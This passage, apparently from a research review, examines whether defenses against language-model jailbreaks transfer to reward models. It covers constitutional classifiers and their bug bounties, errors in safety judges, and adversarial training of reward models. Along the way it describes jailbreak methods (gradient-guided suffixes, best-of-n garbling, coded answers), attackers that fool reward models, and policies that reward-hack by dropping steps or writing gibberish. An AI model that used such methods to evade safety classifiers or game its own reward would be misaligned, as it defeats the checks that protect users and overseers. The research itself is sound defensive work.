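In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) measured how transfer changes with model size. They turned language models into classifiers by replacing the output layer, as in a reward model. They used Pythia models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters and repeated parts of the study on Qwen2.5. Two of the six classification tasks came from a dataset of human preference comparisons, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. The others included spam detection and movie reviews.

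Each round of adversarial training attacked 200 more examples with a gradient-guided search for a ten-token suffix, then trained the model on a mix of 1,000 clean and attacked examples. On several tasks, the attack success rate fell from above 90% to below 20% after five rounds. With more rounds, it fell below 5% at every model size.

The next tests changed the attack gradually. Doubling the number of search steps barely changed the pattern, and models of every size kept improving. Models of every size also resisted a weaker search that builds its suffix one token at a time, roughly in proportion to how well they resisted the original attack.

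Next they moved the ten tokens from the end of the text to a point 90% of the way through. Here size mattered. Large models kept most of their robustness, while small ones improved slowly or stopped improving. When the attack moved to the very beginning, no model of any size reliably resisted it. (They ran that test with one random seed, because it is expensive.)

Transfer also depended on the difficulty of the task. The defense of a half-billion-parameter Qwen model transferred to the new position on spam but not on harmlessness, which is closer to what a reward model does.

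FAR AI's 2024 post *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?* reported that training on random suffixes protected against gradient-guided ones only in larger models, but in the later study, small models benefited more. Their failure rate fell from above 95% to below 75%. Howe and colleagues suspect that small models can improve this much by learning a crude rule about strange suffixes, whereas large models need to see more sophisticated attacks to improve.

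For reward models, the most worrying result is the failure at the beginning of the text. That attack used the same search method and number of tokens, and differed only in position. A defense that transfers from jailbreaks to reward hacks must also withstand a change of position, from the prompt to the response. However, the results at the 90% point leave open the possibility that much larger models would withstand that change.

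Howe and colleagues also found that, for a model of a given size, doubling the compute used for adversarial training forced the attacker to use more compute, but less than twice as much, to keep a 2% success rate. The defender fared worse when the model had not been trained on the attack. Larger models shifted the balance toward defense, and if that trend continued far enough, attacking would eventually take more compute than defending. This is an extrapolation from models that are small by current standards.

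### Production safety classifiers

The strongest results against unseen jailbreaks come from separate safety classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's first generation of these. The researchers wrote a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, and had a model without safety training generate requests and answers of each kind as training data. They created more examples by translating and paraphrasing these and by disguising them with known jailbreak techniques. They also prompted a model to invent new attacks, and added harmless text to reduce false alarms.

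The classifier that checks the assistant's output is a language model with a linear layer on top that gives a score after every token, so it is built much like a reward model. In one version, the harmless examples included data collected for training preference models.

Anthropic offered up to $15,000 to anyone who could break a prototype defense with a universal jailbreak, one that gets detailed answers to nearly all of ten dangerous questions. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying (90% confidence interval roughly 3,200 to 7,400). None of the 113 reports they submitted described a jailbreak that got even half-detailed answers to all ten questions. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, too much for it to be deployed.

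A revised version of the classifiers raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points. Sharma and colleagues tested it on 5,681 jailbreak attempts that used techniques missing from its training data. The guarded assistant blocked more than 95% of them, compared with 14% without the classifiers. Detection improved as the researchers added more kinds of disguise to the training data, which fits Hu and colleagues' finding that breadth of coverage matters. These results show transfer to unseen attacks, but only within the subject of chemical weapons.

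*Constitutional Classifiers++* describes attacks that got past the older design by scattering a request through harmless material or having the assistant answer in coded language. These attacks prompted the switch to reading responses in context. In new tests, participants found 13 serious vulnerabilities in the older design with about 695,000 queries. They found one in the new production system with about 198,000 queries over 1,736 hours. The production system refused 0.05% of real traffic.

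The comparison with the older design is uncertain because only one vulnerability was found in the newer one. At the older design's rate, 198,000 queries would reveal about 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and a system no better than it would still yield one or none about 12% of the time. Experts outside the bounty program also found universal jailbreaks for an intermediate version, using automated tools and substantial effort.

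Red-team hours are also an imperfect guide to how well such a classifier would work as a reward. A policy in training gets a running score it can learn to increase, but the bounty participants learned only which answers had passed a threshold, and only after submitting a report. Nasr and colleagues attacked four prompt-injection detectors using a search that did receive a running score, the detector's confidence. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the assistant, the search succeeded at least 90% of the time against three detectors and 71% of the time against the fourth. Most of these detectors are much smaller than Anthropic's classifiers, so size may explain part of the difference in how well they held up.

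Anthropic's red-teaming tested its classifiers as filters, not as rewards. Other researchers have used safety classifiers as rewards, mostly to train attackers. *Model-Agnostic Lifelong LLM Safety via Externalized Attack-Defense Co-Evolution* (2026) describes giving an attacker model a reward of 0 when a classifier labels the target's response safe, ½ when it is controversial and 1 when it is unsafe. Training on this reward alone can lead to reward hacking, where the attacker elicits responses that score as unsafe but have drifted away from the intended harm. To counter this, the attacker gets the reward only if its prompt stays similar enough to the original request. Such reward hacking doesn't show whether the classifier was wrong, since a response can be unsafe and still off topic. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026) addresses the more relevant question of how to validate safety judges for use in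 reinforcement learning.

### Safety judges as targets

The grader was the weakest part of the system in Anthropic's first bounty program. It gave points for each expected detail in an answer, and the most successful participants wrote prompts that produced very long answers, which earned points through their length. Others turned the dangerous question into a harmless one whose answer still matched some of the expected details. Sharma and colleagues believe that many of the high-scoring answers were much less useful than their scores implied. The attackers were human, but they were paid by score and found a familiar kind of reward hack.

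Nasr and colleagues saw an automated version of this when one of their attacker models learned to repeat a target phrase many times. Language models tend to echo repeated text, and the scoring rule rewarded the echo. The team checked all their successful attacks by hand to rule out such cases.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) measures how common the problem is. The researchers ran five attacks on four open-weight models, with 100 harmful requests, and sorted the attacks by their use of a judge:

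- Plain requests, gradient-guided suffixes and rewording by an attacker model count as making no use of the judge's score. (The sorting isn't quite clean, because the rewording method normally does get feedback from a judge.)
- Best-of-n jailbreaking makes up to 10,000 randomly garbled attempts and keeps whatever the judge rates most harmful. It doesn't aim at the judge's errors, but it has many chances to hit one.
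- A variant of gradient-guided search uses reinforcement learning to push the suffix toward outputs that the judge scores as harmful.

A fine-tuned judge called StrongREJECT screened the responses, and people labeled 6,642 of those it had marked as harmful. They rated each from 1 to 5 and counted 3 or more as harmful. What mattered was whether the model had gone along with the request, not whether its answer would work. By the paper's counts, 1,437 of the responses were harmful and 5,205 were not. So about 78% of these apparent successes were judge errors. (The paper prints the percentages the other way round, but its description of the ratings, with fewer responses at each higher level, fits only the counts.)

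The researchers then gave four other judges 2,746 of these responses, half of them harmful. The paper reports the judges' average accuracy as 57% in one place and 53% in another; guessing would get 50%.

These figures understate how accurate safety judges are in general. Every response in the set had already been labeled harmful by one judge, and judges tend to make the same mistakes, so the harmless half consists of unusually hard cases. Accuracy would be far higher on a random sample of responses, most of which would be flat refusals. For reward hacking, however, accuracy on the selected sample is the relevant measure, because policy optimization also selects responses that a judge rates highly.

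Judges seem to be worse at telling harmful responses from harmless ones when the attack uses a judge's score, though the evidence is thin. For one judge and one Llama model, the paper reports the probability that a randomly chosen harmful response scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. It was 0.64 for ordinary gradient-guided search and 0.48, slightly worse than chance, for the variant that uses a judge's score. But judges also did badly on responses to plain requests, and one was right only 45% of the time on that Llama model's answers, so optimization pressure can't be the whole explanation.

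The paper corrects an attack's reported success rate by multiplying it by the judge's precision, the share of flagged responses that are truly harmful. In the paper's lead example, this moves best-of-n jailbreaking from the most successful attack to the least. The correction is probably too harsh when an attack produces several flagged responses to one request, because only one of them has to be harmful for the attack to succeed. If each has an independent 22% chance of being harmful, five of them include at least one harmful response 71% of the time. The paper therefore recommends collecting several flagged responses before calling a model broken.

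This matters for the table of defenses above, because Hu and colleagues used the same StrongREJECT judge. The success rates of 77% to 94% for diffusion-written requests may be too high, and the error may differ between defenses because some of them change the style of the model's output. Judge error probably can't explain the whole gap between those rates and the near-zero rates for garbled copies, but the smaller differences in the table are less reliable.

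Adding more judges may not help, because on several kinds of request the judges agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong. When every other judge had misjudged a response, the remaining judge's accuracy fell as low as 17%. This weakens the case for averaging several reward models, at least when they share training data or base models.

The errors in this study are also all cases of harmless text mistaken for harmful text, which benefit an attacker seeking a high harm score. A policy rewarded for safety would benefit from harmful text that looks safe, but the study could not detect that kind of error because people labeled none of the responses that StrongREJECT had marked as safe.

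### A precedent from image classifiers

Results from image models are more hopeful. In *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier* (2019), Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues changed an image's pixels step by step to raise a classifier's score for a chosen category, such as a kind of dog. With an ordinary classifier, this tends to produce a picture that scores very high but looks like noise, whereas with an adversarially trained one, the picture comes to look like a dog.

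In this report's terms, the classifier was the scorer, and hardening it turned reward hacking into real improvement. This happened even though the classifier had trained only on tiny perturbations of real photographs and the optimizer changed the pixels much more than that. If reward models worked the same way, developers could train them on small perturbations of ordinary responses and expect the policy to write better text, without having to anticipate its exploits.

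Small changes may be harder to handle in text than in images. An image classifier can safely learn to ignore tiny changes to every pixel because they never turn a dog into a cat. In text, changing one digit can make a correct solution wrong, and adding "not" can reverse a piece of advice. A reward model therefore has to ignore some small changes and react strongly to others, and it can't distinguish them by the size of the shift in embedding space.

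The attacks used in training are also weaker for text than for images. For images, gradient methods find damaging perturbations very reliably and with little compute, so a classifier that withstands them can withstand something close to the worst case. Nasr and colleagues still consider gradient-based attacks on text unreliable. Perturbing embeddings avoids that difficulty, but the perturbed inputs no longer correspond to real text. A policy samples whole responses in fairly natural language, the kind of text on which embedding perturbation did worst in tests by Hu and colleagues.

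## Jailbreak-defense methods applied to reward models

Tamber and colleagues ran the most direct test of method transfer so far. They trained reward models with defenses that others had used on chat models, along with some simpler ones, and then attacked the reward models. They also trained policies on a few of the hardened reward models. Some of the methods clearly transfer, though embedding perturbation, one of the main jailbreak defenses, transfers poorly. The policies were slightly better, but it is hard to say which method caused the improvement, or whether reduced reward hacking contributed much to it.

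### When an attack on a reward model succeeds

Deciding whether a jailbreak worked usually requires a judge, and judges make mistakes. For reward models, Tamber and colleagues use a criterion that needs no judge. They take a prompt with a chosen response and a rejected one, and edit the rejected response. The attack succeeds if the edited response scores higher than the chosen one.

The test used 100 prompts from RewardBench 2, a public test set for reward models, with three rejected responses per prompt. It excluded every prompt on which any of the reward models already scored a rejected response above the chosen one, so the successes come from the edits and not from ordinary ranking errors.

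The criterion assumes that a bad response stays bad however much the attacker edits it, which isn't always true after hundreds of edits. In one published example, the rejected response gives instructions for a harmful project, and after 195 word swaps its last few steps became garbled warnings about misuse. The refusal is still the better response because the first five steps are intact, but part of the rise in the edited response's score was justified.

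One attack, sentence injection, has a different success criterion. The attacker inserts an unrelated sentence from Wikipedia or a collection of web passages into the chosen response, and any increase in the score counts as a success.

### The training methods

Three of the five training methods use the same penalty. For each response in a training batch, the developer makes an altered copy and adds

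w · max( 0, R(x, y′) − R(x, y) )²

to the loss. Here y is the original response, y′ the altered copy, and w a weight that sets how much the penalty matters. This is a squared hinge penalty: it is zero as long as the copy scores no higher than the original, and beyond that point it grows with the square of the excess.

Suppose the original scores 1.2 and the copy scores 1.9. The excess is 0.7, and the penalty is its square, 0.49, times w. For token swaps, the medium setting (w = 0.5) adds about 0.25 to the loss and the strong setting (w = 16) adds about 7.8. For comparison, the average pairwise loss on held-out comparisons is about 0.18. If the copy scores 1.3, the penalty is 0.01 times w, so training concentrates on the large errors.

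The penalty needs no human labels, because it assumes that the alterations never improve a response. The three methods differ in how they make the copy:

- Simple edits insert, delete or swap characters at random, or do the same with words.
- Gradient-guided token swaps use one step of the kind of search that produces automated jailbreak suffixes.
- Injection training inserts an unrelated sentence.

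Embedding perturbation uses the ordinary pairwise loss instead of a hinge loss, and it shifts the embedding of every token, including those in the prompt. Paraphrase training penalizes the squared difference between the scores of a response and its paraphrase, so the penalty is the same whether the paraphrase scores too low or too high by a given amount.

Embedding perturbation and gradient-guided swaps come most directly from jailbreak defense. This paper introduces injection training. A combined recipe uses every method except paraphrases. It perturbs the embeddings in every batch and gives each response one of the other three alterations, picked at random.

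Tamber and colleagues applied each method on its own to a 3-billion-parameter Llama reward model at three strengths. They intended the medium strength to give the lowest loss on held-out comparisons. They chose the weak and strong settings to give a held-out loss higher than at medium strength but lower than without adversarial training.

### Which defenses cover which attacks

The attackers used the same three attacks as in training (simple edits, token swaps and sentence injection), but made up to 512 rounds of edits instead of one. They also added a fourth attack that none of the defenses had trained on. It uses a masked language model, which is trained to fill in blanks, to find replacement words that fit the context. Its output is much more readable than that of the other editing attacks.

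The table gives attack success rates in percent, at medium strength except in the last row.

| Training method | Simple edits | Token swaps | Masked-model swaps | Sentence injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.3 | 95.3 | 99.3 | 2.33 |
| Simple edits | 67.0 | 88.0 | 96.0 | 1.79 |
| Token swaps | 73.7 | 68.3 | 97.0 | 2.04 |
| Embedding perturbation | 89.0 | 92.7 | 98.0 | 1.99 |
| Injection | 85.0 | 92.0 | 97.7 | 0.03 |
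| Paraphrase | 92.7 | 94.0 | 98.7 | 2.23 |
| Combined | 62.7 | 64.7 | 97.0 | 0.03 |
| Token swaps, strong | 30.3 | 42.0 | 89.7 | 1.04 |

Tamber and colleagues also computed rank correlations between the strength of training and the number of edits an attacker needed. A correlation of 1 would mean that every increase in strength raised the number of edits. For token-swap training, the correlation was 0.91 for simple edits and 0.72 for masked-model swaps, so robustness to one kind of edit carries over to others. For embedding perturbation, the correlations were 0.40 for simple edits, 0.35 for token swaps and 0.17 for masked-model swaps.

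These correlations measure how consistent the trend is, not how large it is. Where the correlation is 0.72, the success rate of masked-model swaps falls only from 99.3% to 89.7%, even at the strong setting.

The weak result for embedding perturbation is surprising, because the same kind of training cut the success rate of garbled requests from 99% to zero in Hu and colleagues' tests of chat models. One likely reason for the difference is that those requests were garbled at random, whereas the attacker here keeps the edits that raise the score and builds on them. Another may be how much harm to ordinary performance each study accepted. The chat models became much less willing to answer harmless questions, while Tamber and colleagues considered only perturbation strengths that improved the held-out loss. A larger perturbation might protect a reward model better but make it worse at ranking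 ordinary responses.

Neither of the two methods from jailbreak defense reliably protects against injection. The undefended reward model was already fairly resistant, with injection succeeding 2.33% of the time, so there was little to fix. With embedding perturbation, the success rate was 3.97%, 1.99% and 4.01% at the three strengths. Strong token-swap training reduced it to 1.04%. Injection training nearly eliminated successful injections and also protected against the editing attacks better than embedding perturbation did, with correlations between 0.43 and 0.64.

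Tamber and colleagues conclude that combining methods typically gives the strongest robustness. That holds at medium strength, but strong token-swap training alone (last row of the table) beat the medium combined recipe on all three editing attacks. Their accuracy on two standard benchmarks was nearly the same (62.8% for strong token-swap training and 62.9% for the combined recipe, against 63.3% for the undefended model). The combined recipe was clearly better only on injection. The researchers also trained a strong combined version but report attack results only for the medium one, so we can't separate the benefit of combining methods from the benefit of stronger training.

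Masked-model swaps still succeed 97.0% of the time against the combined recipe. This is the least encouraging figure in the table because these swaps produce fluent text, as a policy does. Tamber and colleagues caution against treating high success rates as failure, since their search is deliberately large, and the average number of steps did rise from 49 to 83. The size of the search also mattered in their tests on a retrieval model, which ranks documents for a query. Training on simple edits cut the attack success rate from 72% to 9% under a small search, but only from nearly 100% to 78% under the full search.

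It is also unclear how large these effects are compared with ordinary variation between reward models. Tamber and colleagues attacked three public reward models from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family, which were trained on 26 million comparisons and, as far as they know, had no adversarial training. Against the 3-billion-parameter version, simple edits succeeded 57.3% of the time, token swaps 68.3% and masked-model swaps 89.7%. That version is therefore about as robust as a model trained with the combined recipe. But against the 1-billion and 8-billion versions, simple edits and token swaps succeeded between 84% and 88% of the time. So neither size nor the amount of data explains the difference, and a result for one hardened model might not repeat on another.

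### Editing a response and writing one

All these attacks start from an existing response, but a policy can generate any text. Tiwari and colleagues found a case where this difference matters greatly. Before training policies against step-level reward models, they attacked three of these models by adding optimized tokens to flawed solutions. With 100 tokens, the average score from a 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork model rose from 0.24 to 0.95. The same tokens raised its scores on new problems from 0.31 to 0.92. Scores from a 7-billion-parameter Skywork model changed only a little. The attack failed on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, whose average score fell from 0.66 to 0.44.

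The Qwen model was the most robust of the three by this test, but it was also the one whose reward a policy drove to the maximum within 100 steps without solving any problems.

The scoring rule probably explains the contradiction. The Qwen model scores a solution by its lowest-scoring step, so extra tokens can't raise the score while the wrong step is still there. The policy exploited this rule by leaving out the steps, which an attack that keeps the flawed solution in place can't do. The token tests used only eight solutions for each model, but this case shows that a reward model can withstand a strong editing attack and still be easy for a policy to exploit.

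A trained attacker can also move much further from ordinary text than local edits usually do. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (2026) uses a fixed random permutation of tokens to turn the attacker's output into nonsense. Before reinforcement learning, 1.125% of this nonsense outscored reference answers from GPT-5. Afterward, 100% of it did, with an average reward of 43.8 against 17.5 for the reference answers. The success rates in the table above are therefore weak evidence of what happens when the attacker can learn.

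### The reinforcement-learning test

Tamber and colleagues tested their combined recipe by training Llama policies with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters on reward models of the same size. For each size, they compared an undefended reward model with two that used the combined recipe, one at the medium setting and one at the strong setting. Each run made one pass over the prompts, with four responses per prompt and a KL penalty of β = 0.01 or 0.02.

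Policies trained on the hardened reward models generally stayed closer to their starting point. Divergence per token was highest with the undefended reward model, lower with the medium recipe and lowest with the strong one.

Gemini 3 Flash then judged the 8-billion-parameter policies' responses to 1,774 prompts from two public benchmarks. Against the policy trained on the undefended reward model, the policy trained with the medium recipe won 46.3% of comparisons and lost 42.6% at β = 0.01, and won 46.1% and lost 39.9% at β = 0.02. Excluding ties, its win rates were 52% and 54%. Its average margins were 0.07 and 0.10 on the judge's scale from −2 to 2, and the strong recipe produced the same margins.

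The differences are statistically significant, but the test accounts only for variation between prompts, not between training runs. The margins are small enough that training with another random seed might change the conclusion.

#### Was there reward hacking to prevent?

Tamber and colleagues interpret the results as reduced reward hacking. That interpretation is less certain because, in the same experiment at β = 0.01, the policy trained on the undefended reward model still beat the model it started from, 55.5% to 39.2%.

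The policy also improved more with the looser penalty, with an average margin over the starting model of 0.29 at β = 0.01 and 0.21 at β = 0.02. If it had been exploiting the reward model heavily, loosening the penalty should have reduced that margin. The advantage of the hardened reward models was slightly larger under the tighter penalty, where there should be less exploitation to prevent. These differences are small, but they suggest that training stopped before the point where gold reward typically starts to fall.

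The hardened reward models' robustness may well have helped their policies win in a way that benchmark accuracy doesn't measure. Better ranking of ordinary responses could also explain the wins, since the medium version at 8 billion parameters averaged 67.8% accuracy on two benchmarks and the undefended model averaged 66.9%. But Tamber and colleagues reasonably reply that the strong version had an accuracy of only 67.1% and a slightly worse held-out loss than the undefended model, and its policies won by the same margin.

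#### What lower drift means

Lower divergence is weak evidence of robustness, because a reward model that distinguishes less between responses also gives the policy less reason to move. Suppose the rewards of the starting model's responses follow a bell curve with standard deviation s. The optimal policy under the KL penalty then has a divergence of

s² / (2β²)

Halving the spread of the rewards cuts the drift to a quarter, even if the reward model is just as easy to fool.

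Tamber and colleagues ruled out the simplest version of this problem. They rescaled each reward model's scores to the same average and spread on the starting model's responses, then rescaled the differences between responses again in every training batch. If hardening shrank all of a reward model's scores by the same factor, the drift would therefore not change.

A change in the shape of the reward could still affect how far the policy moves. If a hardened reward model barely distinguishes between good responses, rescaling its rewards magnifies the remaining noise, and successive updates partly cancel out. The policy then moves less, even though the reward model is no harder to exploit.

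However, lower drift can't by itself explain why the policies were better. A tighter penalty also limits drift, but it made the result worse with the undefended reward model.

#### What a gold reward would add

This experiment measures quality by one judge's preference at the end of training. A judge may share some of a reward model's weaknesses, such as a bias toward polished prose. A single final comparison also can't show whether quality peaked earlier in training.

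*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* includes the kind of check missing here, plotting the true reward alongside the proxy reward throughout training. Its method is also adversarial in spirit, but it perturbs the reward model's weights instead of its input. For each response, it computes the smallest weight change that would move the score from above average to below average, or the reverse. It then uses the sizes of these changes to reweight the responses in training. In the published run, this prevented reward hacking and the true reward kept improving.

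In reinforcement learning, Tamber and colleagues tested only the combined recipe, so the result doesn't show that any single jailbreak-defense method helps. Injection training, which didn't come from jailbreak defense, may have helped most, because a policy can easily add an irrelevant sentence to its answers but is unlikely to produce hundreds of typos or gradient-guided swaps.

### Conflicting results on paraphrases

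Paraphrase training did almost nothing in the tests by Tamber and colleagues, with correlations of 0.14 or less for every editing attack. An earlier study had found it quite effective. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, trained a reward model to minimize

( R(x, y) − s )² + α · ( R(x, y) − R(x, ỹ) )²

where s is the response's rating in the training data, ỹ a paraphrase of the response, and α = 10. They then measured how much the accuracy of the reward model fell under 28 fixed transformations. These included typos, extra quotation marks, translation into Spanish and back, and a different format for the final answer.

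On a set of difficult chat comparisons, the average drop in accuracy shrank from 16.6 to 8.7 percentage points. Nearly all of this improvement came from transformations the model had never trained on. The drop for paraphrases themselves hardly changed, from 6.6 to 6.4 points.

However, a bit more than half of the reduction in the accuracy drop comes from the regularized model's lower accuracy on the original comparisons, which was 66.4% instead of 70.6%. The rest comes from its higher accuracy on the transformed comparisons, which rose from 54.1% to 57.7%.

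The safety results are the most relevant to transfer from jailbreaks because the transformations there included known jailbreak prompts. Wu and colleagues tested whether these prompts would make a reward model score a harmful answer above a refusal. Accuracy averaged over all transformations of the safety comparisons fell from 75.3% with standard training to 73.1% with paraphrase training. They suspect the drop occurred because their training data had no explicit safety examples.

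The strength of the paraphrase term could explain part of the disagreement between the two studies. Wu and colleagues gave it a weight of 10, while Tamber and colleagues used weights of about 0.0005 to 0.002. The scores are on different scales, so the weights aren't directly comparable, but a gap of more than a thousandfold is too large to dismiss. The tests also differ. A fixed transformation tries only one change, so it misses weaknesses that a search with hundreds of steps will find.

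Wu and colleagues also tested their reward model under optimization, using best-of-64 sampling and fine-tuning on the selected responses. A Llama judge preferred the results to those from a standard reward model in up to 59% of comparisons. This effect is larger than in the reinforcement-learning test above, but the judge model also wrote the paraphrases used in training, so the reward model may have learned the judge's preferences.

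An experiment by Tiwari and colleagues suggests an upper limit on what paraphrase training could achieve. They trained a policy using rewards from the smaller Skywork model, then had its solutions rephrased without changing the mathematics. Training raised the average reward from 0.246 to 0.641, and rephrasing lowered it to 0.472, so 43% of the gain depended on wording. The rest remained even though the policy solved at most 3% to 4% of its training problems. A reward model that ignored wording completely would therefore still have rewarded many wrong solutions.

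In the same study, rephrasing ordinary solutions changed the 7-billion-parameter Skywork model's scores by only 0.02 on average, while rephrasing the policy's solutions lowered the smaller model's scores by 0.17. The two models differ in size, but a reward model can probably be insensitive to wording in ordinary text and still be sensitive to it in text that a policy has optimized. Paraphrases of the policy's own responses might therefore be more useful than paraphrases of the original training data.

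### Editing what the reward model reads

Some jailbreak defenses, such as Circuit Breakers, act on a model's internal representations. The closest equivalent for reward models so far is *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026), which involves no training. A typical reward model computes its score as w · h, where h is a list of numbers that represents the prompt and response, and w is a list of weights in the last layer. *HARVE* changes only w.

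They start with pairs of responses in which one is good and the other a "hacked" version of it, with a flaw such as a fake citation or a missing caveat. From these they keep the pairs where the reward model scores the hacked response higher. For each type of flaw, the average difference in h between the hacked and good responses gives a direction. They then compute

w′ = w − α · P w

where P w is the part of w that lies along these directions. If the hacked responses for one type of flaw led by 0.8 points on average in the pairs that fooled the model, the lead becomes (1 − α) · 0.8. It disappears at α = 1, and at α = 1.25 the good responses lead by 0.2. The chosen values of α ranged from 1.1 to 2.5.

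Liu and colleagues tested eight reward models with 0.6 to 20 billion parameters. Many of the test questions concerned law and compliance, and lawyers had drafted or revised the good answers. For each model, the researchers removed the directions for the three or four types of flaw it handled worst. On new examples of those flaws, the share of pairs ranked correctly rose by an average of 21.1 percentage points according to the paper's summary, though the results it lists for each model average 24.0. Fine-tuning on the same examples mixed with ordinary comparisons, which is adversarial training with a fixed set of attacks, raised that share by about 7 points.

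The gains barely extended to other flaws. The paper reports that performance on these flaws improved for all eight models, but its table shows a decline for three, and the average gain is about 1 point. The jailbreak defenses showed the same pattern, protecting well against known attacks but little against new ones.

Liu and colleagues didn't use the edited reward models to train policies or select responses. The edit removes at most four directions from a representation with a thousand or more dimensions, so a policy trained against an edited model could still learn to produce responses that score well along any of the remaining directions.

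### Speech and step-level verifiers

Embedding perturbation may suit some other kinds of reward model better than it suits text reward models. *RRPO* (2025) perturbs the high-level embeddings of a reward model for emotional speech during training. This is meant to keep a speech model from learning to add subtle distortions that raise the reward but make the audio sound worse. Because a speech model can produce small distortions, the perturbation resembles the attack more closely than it does for text.

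For verifiers that check each step of a mathematical solution, the nearest work uses a learned attacker instead of perturbations. Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, trained one 8-billion-parameter model to rewrite correct steps as wrong ones and another to detect them. The attacker scores 1 for a wrong step that the verifier accepts, 0 for a wrong step that the verifier detects, and −1 for a step that is still correct. An automatic comparison with the reference solution determines which steps are wrong. Half of the verifier's training examples are correct steps, and the rest come from current and earlier versions of the attacker, so that the verifier can still detect the earlier versions' errors.

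When the resulting verifier chose among candidate steps, other models solved 3.4 percentage points more problems on average than with the strongest earlier verifier, and 5.3 points more on problems unlike the training data. But the verifier chose from at most five candidates per step, which is a divergence of at most about 0.8 per step by the best-of-n formula. The model that wrote the candidates was also not trained on the verifier's scores.

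## Attack models trained to fool reward models

Automated red-teaming of chat models often trains one language model to write prompts that make another fail. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* traces this approach to a 2022 study by Perez and colleagues. Bukharin and colleagues applied the same idea to reward models in a system called Adv-RM. Their attacker writes responses instead of prompts, and a second reward model replaces the judge that decides whether an attack produced something bad. Adv-RM is a fairly direct case of method transfer, and it works better than most of the borrowed defenses in the last section, though it requires considerable compute.

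### How Adv-RM finds failures

The attacker starts as an ordinary 8-billion-parameter Llama model and learns by reinforcement learning. For a response y to a prompt x, it earns

R₁(x, y) − λ R₂(x, y)  if R₁(x, y) > T(x)

R₁(x, y) − C  otherwise

R₁ is the score from the target reward model and R₂ is the score from the second one. The threshold T(x) is the average R₁ score of the starting model's responses to the prompt, and C is a penalty meant to deter responses that score below the threshold. Bukharin and colleagues rescaled both reward models' scores to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and tried values of λ from 8 to 12.

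Suppose λ is 10. A response that scores 1 on the target and −2 on the second model gets a reward of 21, while one that scores 1 on both gets −9. Once a response is past the threshold, scoring one point higher on the target adds only 1 to the reward, while scoring one point lower on the second model adds 10. So the attacker mostly learns to write text that scores very low on the second model and only moderately high on the target. A policy in training has no such incentive, because its reward doesn't include a second score.

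An attacker's response becomes training data only if the target scores it above the threshold and the disagreement R₁ − λR₂ is more than 1.96 standard deviations above its average for the starting model's responses. If disagreement followed a bell curve, about 2.5% of those responses would exceed this cutoff.

The filter matters because disagreement between reward models indicates little about quality until it is large. Bukharin and colleagues found that the correlation between disagreement and gold reward was −0.05 for the starting model's responses and −0.70 for the attacker's. This is also a reason not to use the simpler defense of subtracting the disagreement from the reward throughout policy training, which would mostly add noise for ordinary responses.

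About 1,000 surviving examples then join the training data as rejected responses, and after two rounds the attack no longer worked.

### How often the attack succeeds

In the synthetic test, a 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied the gold reward. The target and the second reward model had 8 billion parameters each and differed only in the order of their training data. An attack succeeded on the standard criterion if the target scored one response of a pair higher and the gold model scored the other higher. On the strict criterion, the target had to score the attack above the starting model's average, and the gold model had to score it more than 1.96 standard deviations below average. The table gives success rates in percent on 128 test prompts.

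| Attack | Standard | Strict |
|---|---|---|
| Adv-RM attacker | 100 | 100 |
| Synonym swaps (TextFooler) | 18.8 | 0 |
| Ordinary policy, trained too long | 7.6 | 1.3 |
| Rewriting in another style | 0 | 0 |
| Response taken from another prompt | 0 | 0 |

Adv-RM gave its attacker four attempts per prompt and kept the one with the most disagreement. The attacker's strict success rate on the training prompts was 92.9%. It fell to 73.3% without the filter, to 16.4% with equal weights on the two reward models, and to zero without the threshold.

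For the third row, Bukharin and colleagues trained a policy for three times the number of steps that gave the best result. Its responses often remained good, with quirks such as too much formatting. The attacker therefore finds failures that an ordinary policy had rarely reached by that point. These failures help show which flaws the reward model would not penalize, but they are a poor guide to what a policy will do next.

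Bukharin and colleagues also attacked three leading public reward models with 27, 70 and 340 billion parameters. The paper's introduction reports success rates above 80%, but the rates based on human ratings of 50 attacks per model were 100%, 83% and 79%. A Llama judge agreed with the humans on the first and third models but rated only 24% of the attacks on the second as successful. They suspect that the attacks fool judges as well as reward models.

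Each reward model had its own weakness. One gave high scores to responses that repeated the prompt, another to long answers even with nonsense in the middle, and the third to responses without punctuation. Attacks transferred weakly at best to or from the 27-billion-parameter model, and not at all between the other two. This is discouraging for data transfer, because if examples that fool one reward model don't fool another, examples that fooled a chat model probably won't help much either.

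### What the examples did for policy training

Bukharin and colleagues trained 8-billion-parameter policies on the hardened reward models. Training could continue for about three times as many steps before reward hacking set in (two to three times in the detailed results on real data). In the experiments with a gold reward, that reward peaked only slightly higher than with conventional training. Most of the benefit came after the peak, when the gold reward stayed high instead of falling. A developer who could see the gold reward would gain little, since stopping at the peak would do nearly as well. Real developers usually can't see it, so the extra margin is useful.

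RRM, a method from other researchers, takes much less compute and also did well. It adds comparisons in which the worse response comes from a different prompt. Such responses never fooled the target in the table above, yet training on them stabilized the policy considerably, though less than Adv-RM did. This seems at odds with Hu and colleagues' finding that chat models benefit much less from training on ineffective attacks than on effective ones. Perhaps any examples that penalize irrelevant text help a reward model, and the trained attacker adds cases for which those examples aren't enough.

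Policies did best with about 1,000 attack examples and got worse with more. Bukharin and colleagues attribute the decline to a lack of variety. An attacker trained by reinforcement learning tends to converge on a few tricks, and a reward model can overfit to them. The whole procedure took 672 GPU-hours, compared with 224 for conventional training.

Adv-RM training barely changed the reward model's accuracy on a standard benchmark, which rose from 83.3% to 84.0%. On the benchmark's safety questions, accuracy fell from 85.4% to 85.1%. These results give no sign that Adv-RM improves a reward model's judgment of harmful requests.

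The attack's failure after two rounds also reflects the limits of this particular attacker, which can only write what a language model would plausibly write. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, an attacker without that limit fooled the reward model ranked first on a public benchmark. It used only the model's scores and succeeded even though random gibberish scored very badly.

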